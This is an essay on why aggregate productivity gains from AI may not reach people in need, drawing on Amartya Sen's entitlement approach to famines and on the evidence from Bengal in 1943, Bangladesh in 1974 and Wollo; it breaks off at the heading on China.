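# Why aggregate productivity gains from AI may not translate into welfare for those who need it

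## What is claimed for AI-driven abundance?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now writes software, translates documents, reads medical scans and does a growing share of other work that used to need a trained person. Some of the people who build it expect it to raise the world's output so much that poverty ends, a condition they usually call abundance. The best known are Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. They differ on how the people who most need this output would get any of it.

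Aggregate productivity is an economy's total output divided by its total inputs, including labour, so it does not measure who receives the output. Welfare is how well people's lives go, which for people in need mostly means consumption, health, survival and security. Aggregate productivity can rise for years while the welfare of many people does not improve or even falls. Whether AI will bring this kind of growth is an open question, and optimists have a serious case that it will not.

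### The claim, step by step

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that another year or two of progress at the current rate would probably yield "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Growth would then come from faster science, better technology and more efficient firms, and AI systems that build better AI systems would speed it up further. Governments have long treated growth as fragile, something they might lose by taxing too much. Amodei suspects that powerful AI will upset that assumption and make growth relatively easy to achieve.

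The next claim is that AI will lower costs. This argument goes back at least to Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), which predates ChatGPT. The essay argues that labour drives the cost of goods and services, so once AI can do the work, the price of many kinds of labour will fall toward zero and the price of what labour produces will fall with it. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) adds that when useful intelligence gets cheaper, more work becomes worth doing. A rural clinic that could never pay a specialist to look at every scan might pay for an AI system to do it.

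According to Fortune (2026), Altman predicted that gross domestic product (GDP) might plummet in a "forever deflationary world". GDP measures what an economy produces at the prices people pay, so a treatment that used to cost $10,000 and now costs $10 adds only $10 to the total, even though it helps the patient just as much. Statisticians try to correct for falling prices, with mixed success. If Altman is right, GDP could shrink while people's lives improve, which is another reason to distinguish aggregate output from welfare.

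The goods must then reach people, either because prices fall until a small income buys plenty or because the new income is shared. Altman has tended to stress falling prices. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* summarises a speech in which he forecast cheaper production, faster growth and better access to health care and education, along with the disruption of many current jobs. Musk talks more about income. Stanciuc (2026), in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*, reports his remarks at the White House on 29 September 2026, where he said the most likely result of AI and humanoid robots was an "age of abundance" in which people would receive a universal high income instead of a basic one.

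The final claim is that AI will end need, and Musk has put it most bluntly. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes him as saying that "there will be no poverty in the future" and that work will be optional in less than twenty years, perhaps in ten or fifteen. *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future* (Fore, 2026) reports that by September he was suggesting money might lose its importance.

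The Industrial Revolution is a reason to take these claims seriously. Koopman (2026), in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, contrasts it with the Renaissance, when rich patrons paid for art while an English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than it had in 1475. Industrial technology spread far beyond the rich. Around 1800, one English child in three died before the age of five; today it is about one in 200. Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, credits diffusion, meaning that ordinary people could adopt new technology and build on it without a prince's permission.

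Those mortality figures are the optimists' best evidence, but they do not establish the cause. The same two centuries also brought sewers, vaccination, public schools and the welfare state, and comparing two dates cannot separate their effects from those of steam engines and cheap cloth. One of Koopman's own examples supports a role for government, since the South Kensington Museum, which lit its galleries with gas so that working people could visit after their shifts, was a government museum.

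### Whether the last step needs policy

Musk comes closest to holding that plenty ends poverty by itself, although someone would still have to pay any income, high or basic. At the White House he told reporters that everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone present, including himself. "Not if they haven't got a job," one of them called back. Musk answered that jobs have always changed. In discussing this exchange, Stanciuc notes that the United States spent $14,775 per person on health care in 2024, almost twice the average of comparable rich countries, while 26.7 million people there had no health insurance for all of the following year. The spending partly reflects high American prices, so it is a poor measure of how much care there is. But the reporter had a point, because Americans get a good deal of their medical care through their jobs, and a greater supply of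 care does not change that.

Koopman also expects the benefits to spread without redistribution, but he attaches conditions. He gives much of the credit for the Industrial Revolution to democracy, individual rights and the freedom to innovate, and he fears that the AI regulation Altman and other executives want would entrench their own companies.

Altman has said for years that sharing the gains takes deliberate action. In the 2021 essay, he warned that unless public policy adapts, "most people will end up worse off than they are today", and he proposed taxing companies and land. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. They grant that many of electricity's benefits arrived unevenly, and they write that a future in which everyone can use AI "will not happen automatically". The history of rural electrification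 supports their point. In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten American farms still had no mains electricity, and most of them got it only after the federal government began lending money for rural power lines.

Altman's more recent statements vary in emphasis. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Altman Says the Use of AI is 'Non-Negotiable'* reports that he told a G20 meeting that the growth on offer is "too high to ignore", and likened a country that rejects AI to one that refused electricity a century ago. He was more guarded at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), a Chinese news report on the speech, he warned of power gathering in a few hands and said that the gains from science and growth should serve the people. He has also changed his mind about how to share the gains. Knight notes that in May Altman said that fixed cash payments alone would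 not be enough, and that citizens should hold a stake in the AI economy.

His company, OpenAI, takes the same position. Its April 2026 policy paper, quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, says that earlier technological transitions created more prosperity but "required proactive political choices" to turn growth into opportunity and security. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that OpenAI's proposals range from the tax system to the length of the working day. Critics called the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as early and exploratory.

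Amodei is the most explicit of the three. He fears that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality" setting that is very hard to change. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, he writes, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support, which governments could fund by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. He thinks fast growth would make this support affordable. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company page with the same title as his essay, also treats sharing as the central economic problem in a world of "unprecedented abundance". It outlines US responses to unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and levels with no precedent.

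Two of the three leading advocates of AI-driven abundance have written that output alone will not deliver it. Koopman suspects their motives, but the admission is worth taking seriously because a company that stands to earn a great deal from AI gains little by inviting the government to tax it. Voluntary giving has so far been no substitute for taxation. Diamandis (2026), himself an optimist, estimates in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* that the gifts Musk and Anthropic announced in October come to roughly two days of American pay.

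### What an average hides

A hypothetical economy of five households shows how output and poverty can rise together. Four households earn 10 each and the fifth earns 60. New machines then raise total output by half. Incomes are measured by what they can buy, so they already account for any fall in prices.

| | Each of four households | Fifth household | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 60 | 100 | 20 |
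| After | 9 | 114 | 150 | 30 |

The mean rises from 20 to 30, which newspapers would report as a boom, but four of the five households are poorer. The fifth has gained 54, which is the total increase of 50 plus the 4 that the others lost. This could happen if the four live on wages and the fifth owns the machines that now do part of their work.

The mean would also be 30 in a much happier case where every household's income grew by half, leaving the four with 15 each and the fifth with 90. Someone who sees only the mean cannot tell these two economies apart.

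The example also contains the best argument for optimism. The fifth household could put the other four back where they started by giving up 4 of the 54 it gained, a little over 7%. When growth is this large, a small share of the gains is enough to leave nobody worse off, which is roughly what Amodei means when he says that growth should supply the tax base. The other four households remain worse off, however, unless the transfer is actually made.

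### How much growth, and on what assumptions

Estimates of how much AI will raise growth vary widely. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an analysis by the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reports that most mainstream economists put the effect at tenths of a percentage point. The effect would be this small if, for example, AI took over tasks that make up 5% of an economy and cut their cost by a quarter. The saving would be 1.25% of output. Spread over ten years, that would add about an eighth of a percentage point to annual growth. A larger effect would require AI to spread to many more tasks or to speed up invention.

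The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from forecasters with strong track records, provides the middle of the range. In its scenario of rapid AI progress, AI experts expect growth of roughly 5% a year in 2050, while economists and the forecasters expect less. All three groups account for regulation and other frictions that slow automation.

The highest growth figure is about 18% a year, which Coefficient Giving bases on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. It assumes that machines can do every task in the economy, including physical work such as cooking and construction. Growth jumps because the number of people no longer limits output. In the simple model that Coefficient Giving uses, machines do some share of all tasks and people do the rest. If machines do 40% of the tasks, doubling the number of machines raises output by only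 about 32%, because there are no more people to do the other 60%. If machines do everything, doubling the number of machines doubles output, and some of that output can be more machines. Other economists have shown that if machines also take over research, the growth rate could keep rising without limit.

These differences become large as growth compounds. Over fifteen years, an extra 0.3 percentage points of annual growth leaves a country less than 5% richer than it would have been. Steady growth of 5% a year slightly more than doubles its income, and 18% a year multiplies it by twelve.

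It is hard to say which estimate is most credible. Coefficient Giving points out that over the past five years, people who expected a lot from AI have predicted its abilities better than sceptics have. That is a reason to doubt the lowest estimates, especially the older ones. It is weaker support for the highest, 18%, which depends on robots that can do physical work such as bricklaying. AI systems can prove theorems but cannot yet do that work.

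The 18% forecast assumes machines that can do every task, and an economy with such machines has the least reason to pay people to work. Anthropic similarly suggests that if the great gains do come, AI will probably have acted as a general substitute for labour. Growth usually reaches people who own little through wages, and wages are weakest in the scenario where there is most to share. Growth may therefore not end poverty by itself. Some concentration of the gains may already be visible. Patel (2026), in *AI boom fuelling global growth but widening economic divide, IMF warns*, reports an October warning from the International Monetary Fund that the AI boom is lifting global growth while its benefits are concentrated in a small group.

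### Who is in need

The people whom abundance is supposed to help are not all equally placed to benefit from it. Some live in extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as living on less than $3 a day. Many of them farm small plots or trade on a small scale, in countries with no large AI company to tax. In the plans above, Amodei writes mainly about American policy, and Anthropic designed its proposals for the United States, though the company hopes the principles will apply elsewhere. A tax on an American company can pay for an income in Ohio, but sending any of the money to Mali would take a further and much less familiar political decision.

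Others are not destitute now but do work for which AI may lower the pay, such as translators, clerks, call-centre staff and junior programmers. Many of them have little to sell except their labour. Some people cannot work, including young children and many who are old, ill or disabled, and they depend on relatives, the state or charity. They have no wages to lose, but they can lose support if AI takes the wages of a relative who pays their rent.

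In February 2026, the blogger ayjay complained that he kept hearing that AI would end poverty but never heard how the AI companies' money would reach the poor. He would accept any scenario that improved on "THEN A MIRACLE OCCURS". The economist Amartya Sen asked much the same question about famines, in which people have starved even though food was available nearby. The question has to be asked about each person individually, in terms of what she will grow, sell, earn, own or be given that brings her any of the new output.

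## How can people go hungry when there is enough food?

People with nothing to pay with can go hungry even when the shops are full. Yet writers on hunger have often looked only at how much food a country has per person. *Poverty and Famines* (Sen, 1981) begins by distinguishing starvation, which is "the characteristic of some people not having enough food to eat," from a shortage of food in the country. A shortage can cause starvation, but so can other things, and it takes an investigation to find out which of them did.

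Sen's 1985 lecture *Food, Economics and Entitlements* quotes a speech that David Ricardo wrote for the British Parliament in 1822 but never delivered. Ricardo was answering another member, who thought it contradictory that people in Ireland could be dying for lack of food while farmers there complained of having too much to sell. Ricardo saw no contradiction, because Irish wages followed the price of potatoes. When the potato crop failed, labourers could not afford grain, which was more expensive, however much of it there was.

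### From what people own to what they can eat

Sen's analysis starts from ownership. Why does a man own this loaf of bread? He bought it with his own money. He got the money by selling a bamboo umbrella, which he had made with his own labour from bamboo on his land, and he inherited the land from his father. Every step relies on a rule that his society accepts. In a market economy with private property, Sen lists four main ones:

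- **Trade:** a person owns what she gets by exchanging something of hers with a willing partner.
- **Production:** she owns what she makes with her own resources, or with resources she has hired.
- **Own labour:** she owns her capacity to work, and therefore what she can earn or make with it.
- **Inheritance and transfer:** she owns what its rightful owner gives or leaves to her.

Other societies add rules or drop them. Wartime Britain had ration coupons, and a welfare state has pensions and unemployment benefit.

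A person's endowment is what she owns before any exchange, such as land, animals, savings and skills. Sen observes in *Hunger and Entitlements* that the ability to work is about the only substantial asset most of humanity has. Her exchange entitlement is what she can get in return for her endowment, such as the rice that a day's wage buys. Sen also counts farming as an exchange with nature, in which a peasant gives seed, land and labour and gets a crop. Her entitlement set contains every combination of goods she could legally end up with by these means, including any state benefits due to her. She will choose only one combination, but the whole set shows whether she had any way to avoid hunger.

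Osmani (1993), in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, describes the link between a person's endowment and entitlement set as a collection of conversion rates. These include the grain a farmer gets from a field, the food a labourer gets for a day's work, and the weekly benefit an unemployed citizen gets in a welfare state.

The simplest formal version covers a person who can only trade, at prices she cannot influence. Write x for her endowment, y for any combination of goods she might want instead, and p for the prices. Her entitlement set is then

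E(x) = {y : p·y ≤ p·x}

In words, she can have anything that costs no more than her endowment would sell for. Let F be the set of all combinations that contain enough food. If no combination is in both E(x) and F, she must starve unless she receives charity or breaks the law. Sen's fuller version adds what she can produce, the taxes she owes and the benefits she can claim, but the test is the same.

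A person can lose the ability to get enough food in two ways. Her endowment can shrink, as when she loses her land, sells her ox or becomes too ill to work. Or the rate at which she can convert her endowment into food can fall, even though she still has all of it. Sen thinks the second kind of loss is harder to trace, which is plausible because nobody has taken anything from her.

Sen's terminology changed, which caused some confusion. *Starvation and Exchange Entitlements* (Sen, 1977) described famine as a failure of exchange entitlement, meaning mainly what people could get in the market. Osmani points out that this left out peasants whose own crops failed and herders whose animals died. By 1981 Sen had included both cases, but Osmani thinks some critics kept arguing against the narrower version.

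### A wage that buys less

Suppose a landless labourer earns 10 a day and his family needs 4 kilos of rice a day. At 2 a kilo, he can buy 5 kilos. Then the price doubles to 4, and his employer raises his wage to 12. He can now buy only 3 kilos, so his family goes hungry even though he has the same job and strength as before and earns more money. He would need 16 a day to buy the 4 kilos.

The price of rice can double without a bad harvest. Suppose 1,000 kilos reach the market every day, and the buyers are 100 labourers' families and 100 families in a nearby town. At first each family spends 10 a day and gets 5 kilos. Then a war contract brings money into the town, and each family there starts spending 28 a day on rice. Each labourer's family now spends 12, which is all it has. Total daily spending rises from 2,000 to 4,000 for the same 1,000 kilos, so the price doubles. Each town family gets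 7 kilos and stores some in case the price rises further, while each labourer's family gets 3. The average is still 5 kilos a family, which is a kilo more than any family needs.

In an appendix to his 1981 book, Sen models a case of this kind more carefully. The model has five groups, a fixed supply of grain and fixed money wages in the countryside. Military spending lets urban workers obtain more grain, which raises its price. Urban workers and large landowners end up with more grain than before, peasants who eat their own crop are unaffected, and rural labourers and village craftspeople get less. Sen designed the model to imitate one part of the Bengal famine of 1943 and calls it a drastic simplification. The labourers' loss follows partly from the assumption of fixed wages, which buy less grain as the price rises. Sen grants that actual wages did rise, though by much less than food prices,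 and if they had kept pace this mechanism would not have worked.

### The same price rise for other people

When the price of rice doubles, how much a person is hurt depends on what they sell. The figures below are invented, like those for the labourer, and everyone starts in roughly the same position.

| | Rice at 2 a kilo | Rice at 4 a kilo |
|---|---|---|
| Labourer | Earns 10, buys 5 kilos | Earns 12, buys 3 kilos |
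| Sharecropper | Receives 5 kilos of the crop | Receives 5 kilos of the crop |
| Barber | Earns 10 from ten haircuts, buys 5 kilos | Earns 8 from eight haircuts, buys 2 kilos |
| Fisherman | Sells his catch for 10, buys 5 kilos | Sells his catch for 8, buys 2 kilos |
| Landowner | Pays a labourer the value of 5 kilos | Pays a labourer the value of 3 kilos |

The landowner gains because he used to sell 5 kilos of rice to pay for a day's work, and now he sells 3 and keeps the other 2.

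A sharecropper farms someone else's land in return for part of the harvest. He may be no richer than the labourer in an ordinary year, but he can eat his share instead of buying food, so prices hardly affect him. Sen argues that a fixed money wage does not protect the labourer when food prices swing sharply. Economists had usually treated that wage as the safer arrangement, since the sharecropper bears more of the risk of a poor harvest. But even a damaged harvest can favour the sharecropper. If a cyclone destroys part of the crop on every farm, landowners need fewer workers and dismiss some labourers, who lose their whole income, while each sharecropper loses only part of his.

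Rice costs the barber more, and he also loses income because hungry labourers put off haircuts, so he can get poorer even if the price of rice stops rising. Sen calls this spread of distress from labourers to the people who sell to them "derived destitution".

Even a fisherman, who produces food, can go hungry. In Bengal, fish was a luxury, and a fisherman survived by selling most of his catch to buy rice, which gave him far more calories for the money. When customers cut back on luxuries, fish gets cheaper relative to rice. Well-off families can then eat more fish, but the fisherman's catch buys less rice and may no longer be enough to live on.

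Very few people are safe from these shifts. Sen describes someone who could feed herself from her own resources, without buying or selling anything, as having "trade-independent security". Theoretical economists often assumed that everyone had it, because that made their models of markets work. A peasant with enough land may have it, but a factory worker does not, and Sen adds that even the factory's owner lacks it unless he keeps a large store of food. Sen thought the most dangerous period in a country's development came after many people had begun to live on wages and before the state had set up social security.

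He explains the absence of famine in rich countries in the same way. Unemployment was high in Britain and America when he was writing, and he argues that benefits, rather than high average incomes, kept the unemployed from starving. He does not test this, and wealth makes benefits easier to pay for.

### Losing the crop and losing the market

Sen reduces all this to one line of arithmetic for people who live by a single product. The most food they can command is

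food = quantity × (price of what they sell ÷ price of food)

For the labourer, the quantity is the number of days worked. The two prices are the same for a farmer who eats what she grows, so they cancel out and the food she has depends only on the size of her harvest.

If that harvest is too small to live on, she suffers a direct entitlement failure. People who sell something to buy food suffer what Sen calls a trade entitlement failure when they can no longer get enough food for it. This can happen because food becomes more expensive relative to what they sell, as it did for the labourer above, or because they sell less, as when a labourer finds no work at all. Some people, such as herders who drink their animals' milk and also sell animals to buy grain, suffer both kinds of failure.

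Osmani prefers to sort failures by where they begin, because the categories of direct and trade failure overlap and leave out the loss of a state benefit. A fisherman may lose his boat, catch too few fish, or find that his catch no longer trades for enough rice. All three count as trade failures, but each needs a different remedy.

A direct failure can look like a simple shortage. If drought ruins every farm in a district, neither the farmers nor the district has food. The difference matters to anyone trying to help, because the drought has also destroyed the farmers' income. Merchants therefore have no reason to bring grain in, and the farmers couldn't afford any that did arrive. If only one farmer's crop fails, she can starve even though the district has plenty of food.

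In his 1985 lecture, Sen distinguishes between "pull", people's power to demand food, and "response", suppliers' ability to deliver it. Giving people money may bring in food when pull has failed, because traders will take food where people can pay for it. But if response has failed because supplies have run out or a few traders have cornered them, money alone may only raise the price.

The size of the harvest still matters, although readers have sometimes taken Sen to say otherwise. *Hunger and Entitlements* gives four reasons. Farmers eat part of what they grow, a bigger supply tends to lower prices, growing food provides jobs, and a government with stored grain can hand it out or sell it during a famine. Sen disputes the assumption that everyone's share rises and falls with the total. In the example above, the labourers' and town families' shares moved far apart while the total stayed the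 same.

### A legal description

Sen uses "entitlement" only for what the law lets a person obtain, not in the everyday sense of what she ought to have. When he says that a starving woman has no entitlement to the rice in a shop, he means that the police would stop her from taking it. He contrasts his use with that of the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose "entitlement theory" is an argument about which holdings are just.

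In *Hunger and Public Action*, Dreze and Sen (1989) give an example of how a legal outcome can be very unfair. Agricultural labourers, who have often made up most of a famine's victims, may have grown the food they cannot afford. Their contract entitles them to a wage, but the crop belongs to their employer, so they have no further legal claim to the harvest even if the wage will not buy enough to live on. They can starve without anyone breaking the law, and in many famines hardly anyone broke it.

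This legal definition deliberately excludes theft and looting as ways of getting food. It also excludes charity that a person merely hopes for, since she cannot demand it, although a gift becomes hers once she receives it. Sen also sets aside people who could obtain food but refuse it out of habit, ignorance or choice. He explains starvation rather than all deaths in a famine, many of which come from epidemics.

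War is the hardest case for the definition. Gasper (1993), in *Entitlements Analysis*, describes a dispute between Osmani and Alex de Waal, who had studied the famines of the 1980s in Sudan and Ethiopia. De Waal objected that soldiers who seize a peasant's grain leave her hungry but do not alter her legal right to it, so her entitlement has not failed. Osmani answered that she has lost the ability to obtain food by legal means, which is what entitlement measures. His answer preserves the claim that every famine involves an entitlement failure by stretching the meaning of "entitlement", and it does little to explain why the soldiers seized the grain.

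A wife can also go hungry in a household that has enough food. The law may treat the food as common property while custom gives the husband first claim on any fish. Dreze and Sen's term "extended entitlements" covers claims like his, which relatives accept as legitimate but no court would enforce.

Reddy and Daoud, in *Entitlements and Capabilities*, accept that Sen's scheme is a tautology, though "an exceedingly helpful" one. If someone could not get enough food, then by definition every route by which she might have got it failed. The useful work is finding out which route failed, for whom and why. Sen's scheme does not predict prices or wages, so an investigator needs a separate theory of those.

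Sen accepts that his view would be wrong about a famine in which people died because they refused food they could have bought, or because looters took what they had. He found little evidence that hungry people in Bengal had refused anything edible, despite a story that rice eaters there had died rather than eat wheat.

### What food is for

Sen is also known for the capability approach, which judges how well a person's life is going by what she is able to do and be, such as staying healthy or taking part in the life of her community. Capabilities are easy to confuse with entitlements because both concern what is open to a person and not only what she ends up with, but a capability set consists of ways of living rather than the goods that make up an entitlement set.

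Two people who can obtain the same things may not be equally well nourished. Dreze and Sen give the example of a pregnant woman, who may be worse nourished than a woman who is not pregnant but has the same command over food and medical care, because the pregnant woman needs more of both. Dirty water or untreated illness can also leave a person undernourished on a diet that would be enough for her neighbour. An analysis of entitlements alone would not show this unless it adjusted the amount of food that counts as enough.

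Reddy and Daoud use the two ideas for different purposes. Capabilities give a reason to care about food and a way of deciding how much is enough. Entitlements explain how a person came to have enough food or to lack it. In their example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving may both have eaten nothing for days, but the one who is fasting could eat if she chose, so neither her entitlement nor her capability has failed.

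### Beyond food

Reddy and Daoud suggest that one could study access to other necessities, such as housing or information, in the same way. But Gasper found that writers who applied the word "entitlement" to new subjects sometimes added little except confusion. He still valued the practice of taking one group and one necessity at a time and examining the rules and institutions through which that group gets it.

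Whether a group risks going without a necessity depends on what its members have to exchange, how much of the necessity they can get for it, and what could change that rate. Suppose an office cleaner in a growing city, whose main asset is her working hours, earns 1,500 a month and rents a small flat for 500, a third of her pay. A large company then moves in, and its well-paid engineers bid up the rent on such flats to 900. Cleaners' pay rises to 1,650, but rent now takes more than half of it, even though the city has as many flats as before. A cleaner who owns her home escapes the increase, and one with a long fixed-rent lease escapes it until the lease ends. A translator whose work AI has made cheaper could face the same difficulty with no change in her rent, because her pay would fall.

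## Do real famines fit the entitlement account?

Sen uses the term "food availability decline" for the view that famines come from a lack of food. If that view is right, food per head should fall before a famine begins, and the places with the least food should suffer most. If Sen's entitlement account is right, the groups that suffer most should be those whose work or goods suddenly buy much less food, even if the harvest was ordinary. He checked both predictions against several famines, starting with the Bengal famine of 1943, which he had lived through as a boy.

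### Bengal, 1943

In 1943 famine struck Bengal, a province of British India close to the front line of the war with Japan. An official commission put the death toll at about 1.5 million, but Sen calculates that the commission's own method gives about three million.

The commission mainly blamed a shortage of rice, and it had good reasons. Japanese forces had taken Rangoon in March 1942, which ended imports from Burma. A cyclone struck in October, followed by heavy rain and a fungus disease. The winter crop, which normally supplied nearly three quarters of Bengal's rice, was 17% below the average of the previous four years.

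Sen added net imports to the crops available in 1943. The total was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% above 1941, when Bengal had no famine. He then included wheat, allowed for population growth and removed imports that had arrived too late, each time choosing assumptions that favoured the commission. Food per head was still nearly 7% higher than in 1941.

The comparison with 1941 makes 1943 look somewhat better than it was, because Sen's figures imply that 1941 was itself about 16% below average. Families may have got through 1941 by eating old stocks that they no longer had in 1943. The commission thought stocks were low in 1943, but one of its members pointed out that nobody had data on them. Sen could only show that average supply over the two years to 1943 was higher than over the two years to 1941.

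Sen's evidence on prices and wages is stronger. In Calcutta, the wholesale price of a maund of rice (about 37 kilos) rose from 13 or 14 rupees in December 1942 to 37 the following August. He took wages from the log books of a farm and a dairy near the town of Bolpur. Between December 1941 and May 1943, an unskilled man's daily wage there rose by 35%, while the price of rice rose more than fivefold. A day's work in May bought about a quarter of the rice it had bought before. Relative to rice, the prices of milk and haircuts had fallen even further than wages.

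The table compares these exchange rates with a survey that the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and his colleagues conducted in 386 villages after the famine. The match is rough because the rates come only from Bolpur, while the survey covered much of rural Bengal.

| Group | What they lived by | Rice it bought in May 1943 (December 1941 = 100) | Families that became destitute, January 1943 to May 1944 |
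|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing families | Fish | 27 | 9.6% |
| Agricultural labourers | A day's unskilled work | 24 | 4.6% |
| Craft workers | Bamboo umbrellas, for example | 43 | 3.8% |
| Peasants and sharecroppers | Their own rice | 100 | 1.3% |

The army feared a Japanese landing, so across a large part of the river country the authorities removed every boat that could carry more than ten people. This added to the problems of fishing families.

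Deaths followed a similar pattern. In five villages in Faridpur district, another survey found that 40% of agricultural labourers' families had been wiped out during 1943, compared with 6% of families who farmed their own or rented land.

Sen calls this a "boom famine". The government paid for the war partly by printing money, and soldiers, builders and factory workers had more to spend on food. Official schemes guaranteed food to more than a million employees in Calcutta, while agricultural labourers mostly got neither higher real pay nor such protection. Farmers and traders held rice back because its price had doubled in a year and loans cost only about 7%. A ban on moving grain between provinces kept out rice from Bihar and Orissa, where the winter crop sold for at most slightly more than half the Bengal price.

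This is good evidence about who suffered, but it cannot show that Bengal had enough rice. A real shortage would also have raised the price of rice and hurt people on fixed wages first. Sen can rule out a shortage only if his harvest figures are right.

### Was the harvest worse than the figures?

The agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick has argued since the 1980s that the official harvest figures are wrong. He points out in *Professor Sen's version* that they were forecasts. Officials estimated the area planted and the likely yield while the rice was still growing, so they could not have allowed fully for what the cyclone did afterwards. He writes in *The Bengal Famine* that three tidal waves struck, about 4,000 square miles suffered, and the fungus then did more harm than the flooding. After the poor harvest, the price of rice in country areas doubled within a month.

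The timing of the price rise supports both men. The price of rice in Calcutta rose about 40% between December 1941 and September 1942. Wartime spending can explain that rise, but the cyclone came too late to have caused it. Most of the total increase, however, came after the storm, when people had reason to expect a bad harvest.

Bowbrick (1986), in *How Sen's Theory Can Cause Famines*, also argues that if Bengal had nearly its usual amount of food while millions starved, other people must have eaten what the starving did not, and he thinks no group could have eaten that much. Whether he is right depends on how many people went short and by how much. Suppose supply was 5% below normal. If a third of the population ate 30% less than usual, the other two thirds would have had to eat 7.5% more, which is easy to believe. If half the population ate 40% less, the other half would have had to eat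 30% more, which is hard to believe.

Sen can answer that much of the missing rice was in storage. Farmers and traders did hold some back, but he also notes that the government found little when it tried to requisition traders' stocks in Calcutta. Without data on stocks, nobody can say how much rice was hidden in the countryside.

Later research has mostly strengthened the case for a shortage. The historian Mark Tauger used records from rice research stations to argue that the fungus destroyed far more of the winter crop than officials realised. Osmani, who generally defends Sen, thinks Goswami's reconstruction of the supply data comes closest to overturning Sen's view of the harvest. Sen's claim that Bengal had no serious shortage now looks doubtful, though the size of the shortfall remains uncertain.

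Bowbrick argues in *Boat denial policy* that whether Sen is right matters a great deal for policy, because Bengal's government shared Sen's diagnosis. It denied that there was a real shortage and blamed inflation, speculation and hoarding. In Bowbrick's view, the government tried Sen's remedies, and three million people died.

Sen agrees that officials thought Bengal had enough food. He says they were about right on the total but "disastrously wrong" in their theory of famines, because they assumed that if there was enough food overall, people could eat. They also did much less than he recommends. They never formally declared a famine. A declaration would have obliged them to organise work and relief, and the governor explained that he did not have the food for the prescribed rations. The government of India had asked London for ships to bring in 600,000 tons of wheat, but in January 1943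 London refused most of the request.

Sen wanted those imports regardless of what had caused the famine. Osmani compares this to helping the victims of an earthquake, which doesn't require undoing the earthquake. Still, Bowbrick's warning has some merit, because crop estimates in poor countries are often bad, and a government that trusts a false report of a good harvest may order food too late.

### Bangladesh and Wollo

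The 1974 famine in Bangladesh is Sen's best case. Severe floods began at the end of June, and by October the average price of rice was 78% higher than in July. At the peak, nearly six thousand relief kitchens fed 4.35 million people, more than 6% of the population. The official death toll was 26,000, but the economist Mohiuddin Alamgir, whose data Sen relies on, estimated about a million excess deaths in the six months from August.

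Bangladesh had more food per head in 1974, the year of its famine, than in any other year between 1971 and 1975. The three worst famine districts, Mymensingh, Rangpur and Sylhet, had all grown more rice than the year before. Districts with more food per head tended to have more famine, partly because the government sent extra grain to places in trouble. Between June and October, the amount of rice a day's wage could buy fell by 70% in Mymensingh and by 58% in the other two, the steepest falls of any district. The link between falling rice wages and famine was weaker across all nineteen districts, so these wages explain much of the pattern but not all of it.

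In the villages surveyed, 88 in every thousand people in wage labourers' households died between August and October, compared with 38 in farmers' households. The floods reached the fields during what was normally the busiest season, so labourers lost their work months before the damaged crop was due to be harvested.

Sen's result depends on which harvest he counts. The damaged winter crop came in at the end of 1974, after the famine, so he leaves it out of that year's supply. He admits in a footnote that counting it in place of the previous winter's crop would turn 1974 from the best year in the series into a low point. His choice is reasonable because people can't eat rice that hasn't been harvested, but traders can raise prices when they expect a shortage. The economist Martin Ravallion later studied the rice markets and concluded that traders had overestimated how scarce rice would become,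 which pushed prices higher than the coming harvest justified. An expected shortage could therefore help cause a famine while plenty of rice was still in store.

The government was also short of grain to give away. The United States threatened to stop food aid because Bangladesh was selling jute to Cuba, and food imports in September and October were less than a fifth of their level a year earlier. Aid resumed only after Bangladesh stopped selling jute to Cuba, when the worst of the famine was nearly over.

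Food ran short in Wollo, a province in north-eastern Ethiopia. The main rains failed in 1972 and the spring rains in 1973. Estimates of deaths in the Ethiopian famines of 1972 to 1974 range from 50,000 to 200,000, and Wollo suffered most. But Sen argues that Ethiopia as a whole still had enough food. Using an official survey that sorted districts by the size of their harvest, he calculates that national output would have fallen by only about 7% even if the worst districts had grown nothing.

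Sen argues that food from the rest of the country did not reach Wollo because farmers there had lost their income along with their crops and could not buy it. People often blamed the roads, but he notes that the main north-south highway ran through the worst-hit area, and that starving people stopped cars on it to beg. Some grain also left Wollo for Addis Ababa and Asmara. Grain prices in Dessie, the province's main market, stayed close to their level before the famine. They should have jumped if hungry people had had money and only transport had been missing.

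Afar herders were among the first to go hungry. Foreign-owned companies had recently converted about 50,000 hectares of the Awash Valley to cotton and sugar plantations, including some of the herders' best dry-season grazing. Many of the herders' animals died in the drought, and the herders got less grain for each one that survived. The new plantations would have counted as growth in Ethiopia's national accounts.

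Later studies suggested that the fall in food supply was worse than Sen had thought. Osmani reports that Stephen Devereux tried to reconcile the two sides by arguing that the shortage hit the better-off victims, while the poorest suffered from a loss of entitlements. Osmani objects that this misuses the term, since anyone left without food by a shortage has also lost their entitlement to it. He is right about the definition, but Devereux's distinction is still useful. A farmer who starves because no grain is for sale, even though he has cattle to sell, needs different help from a dismissed servant who starves because he can't afford the food in the market.

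### China and the state's share

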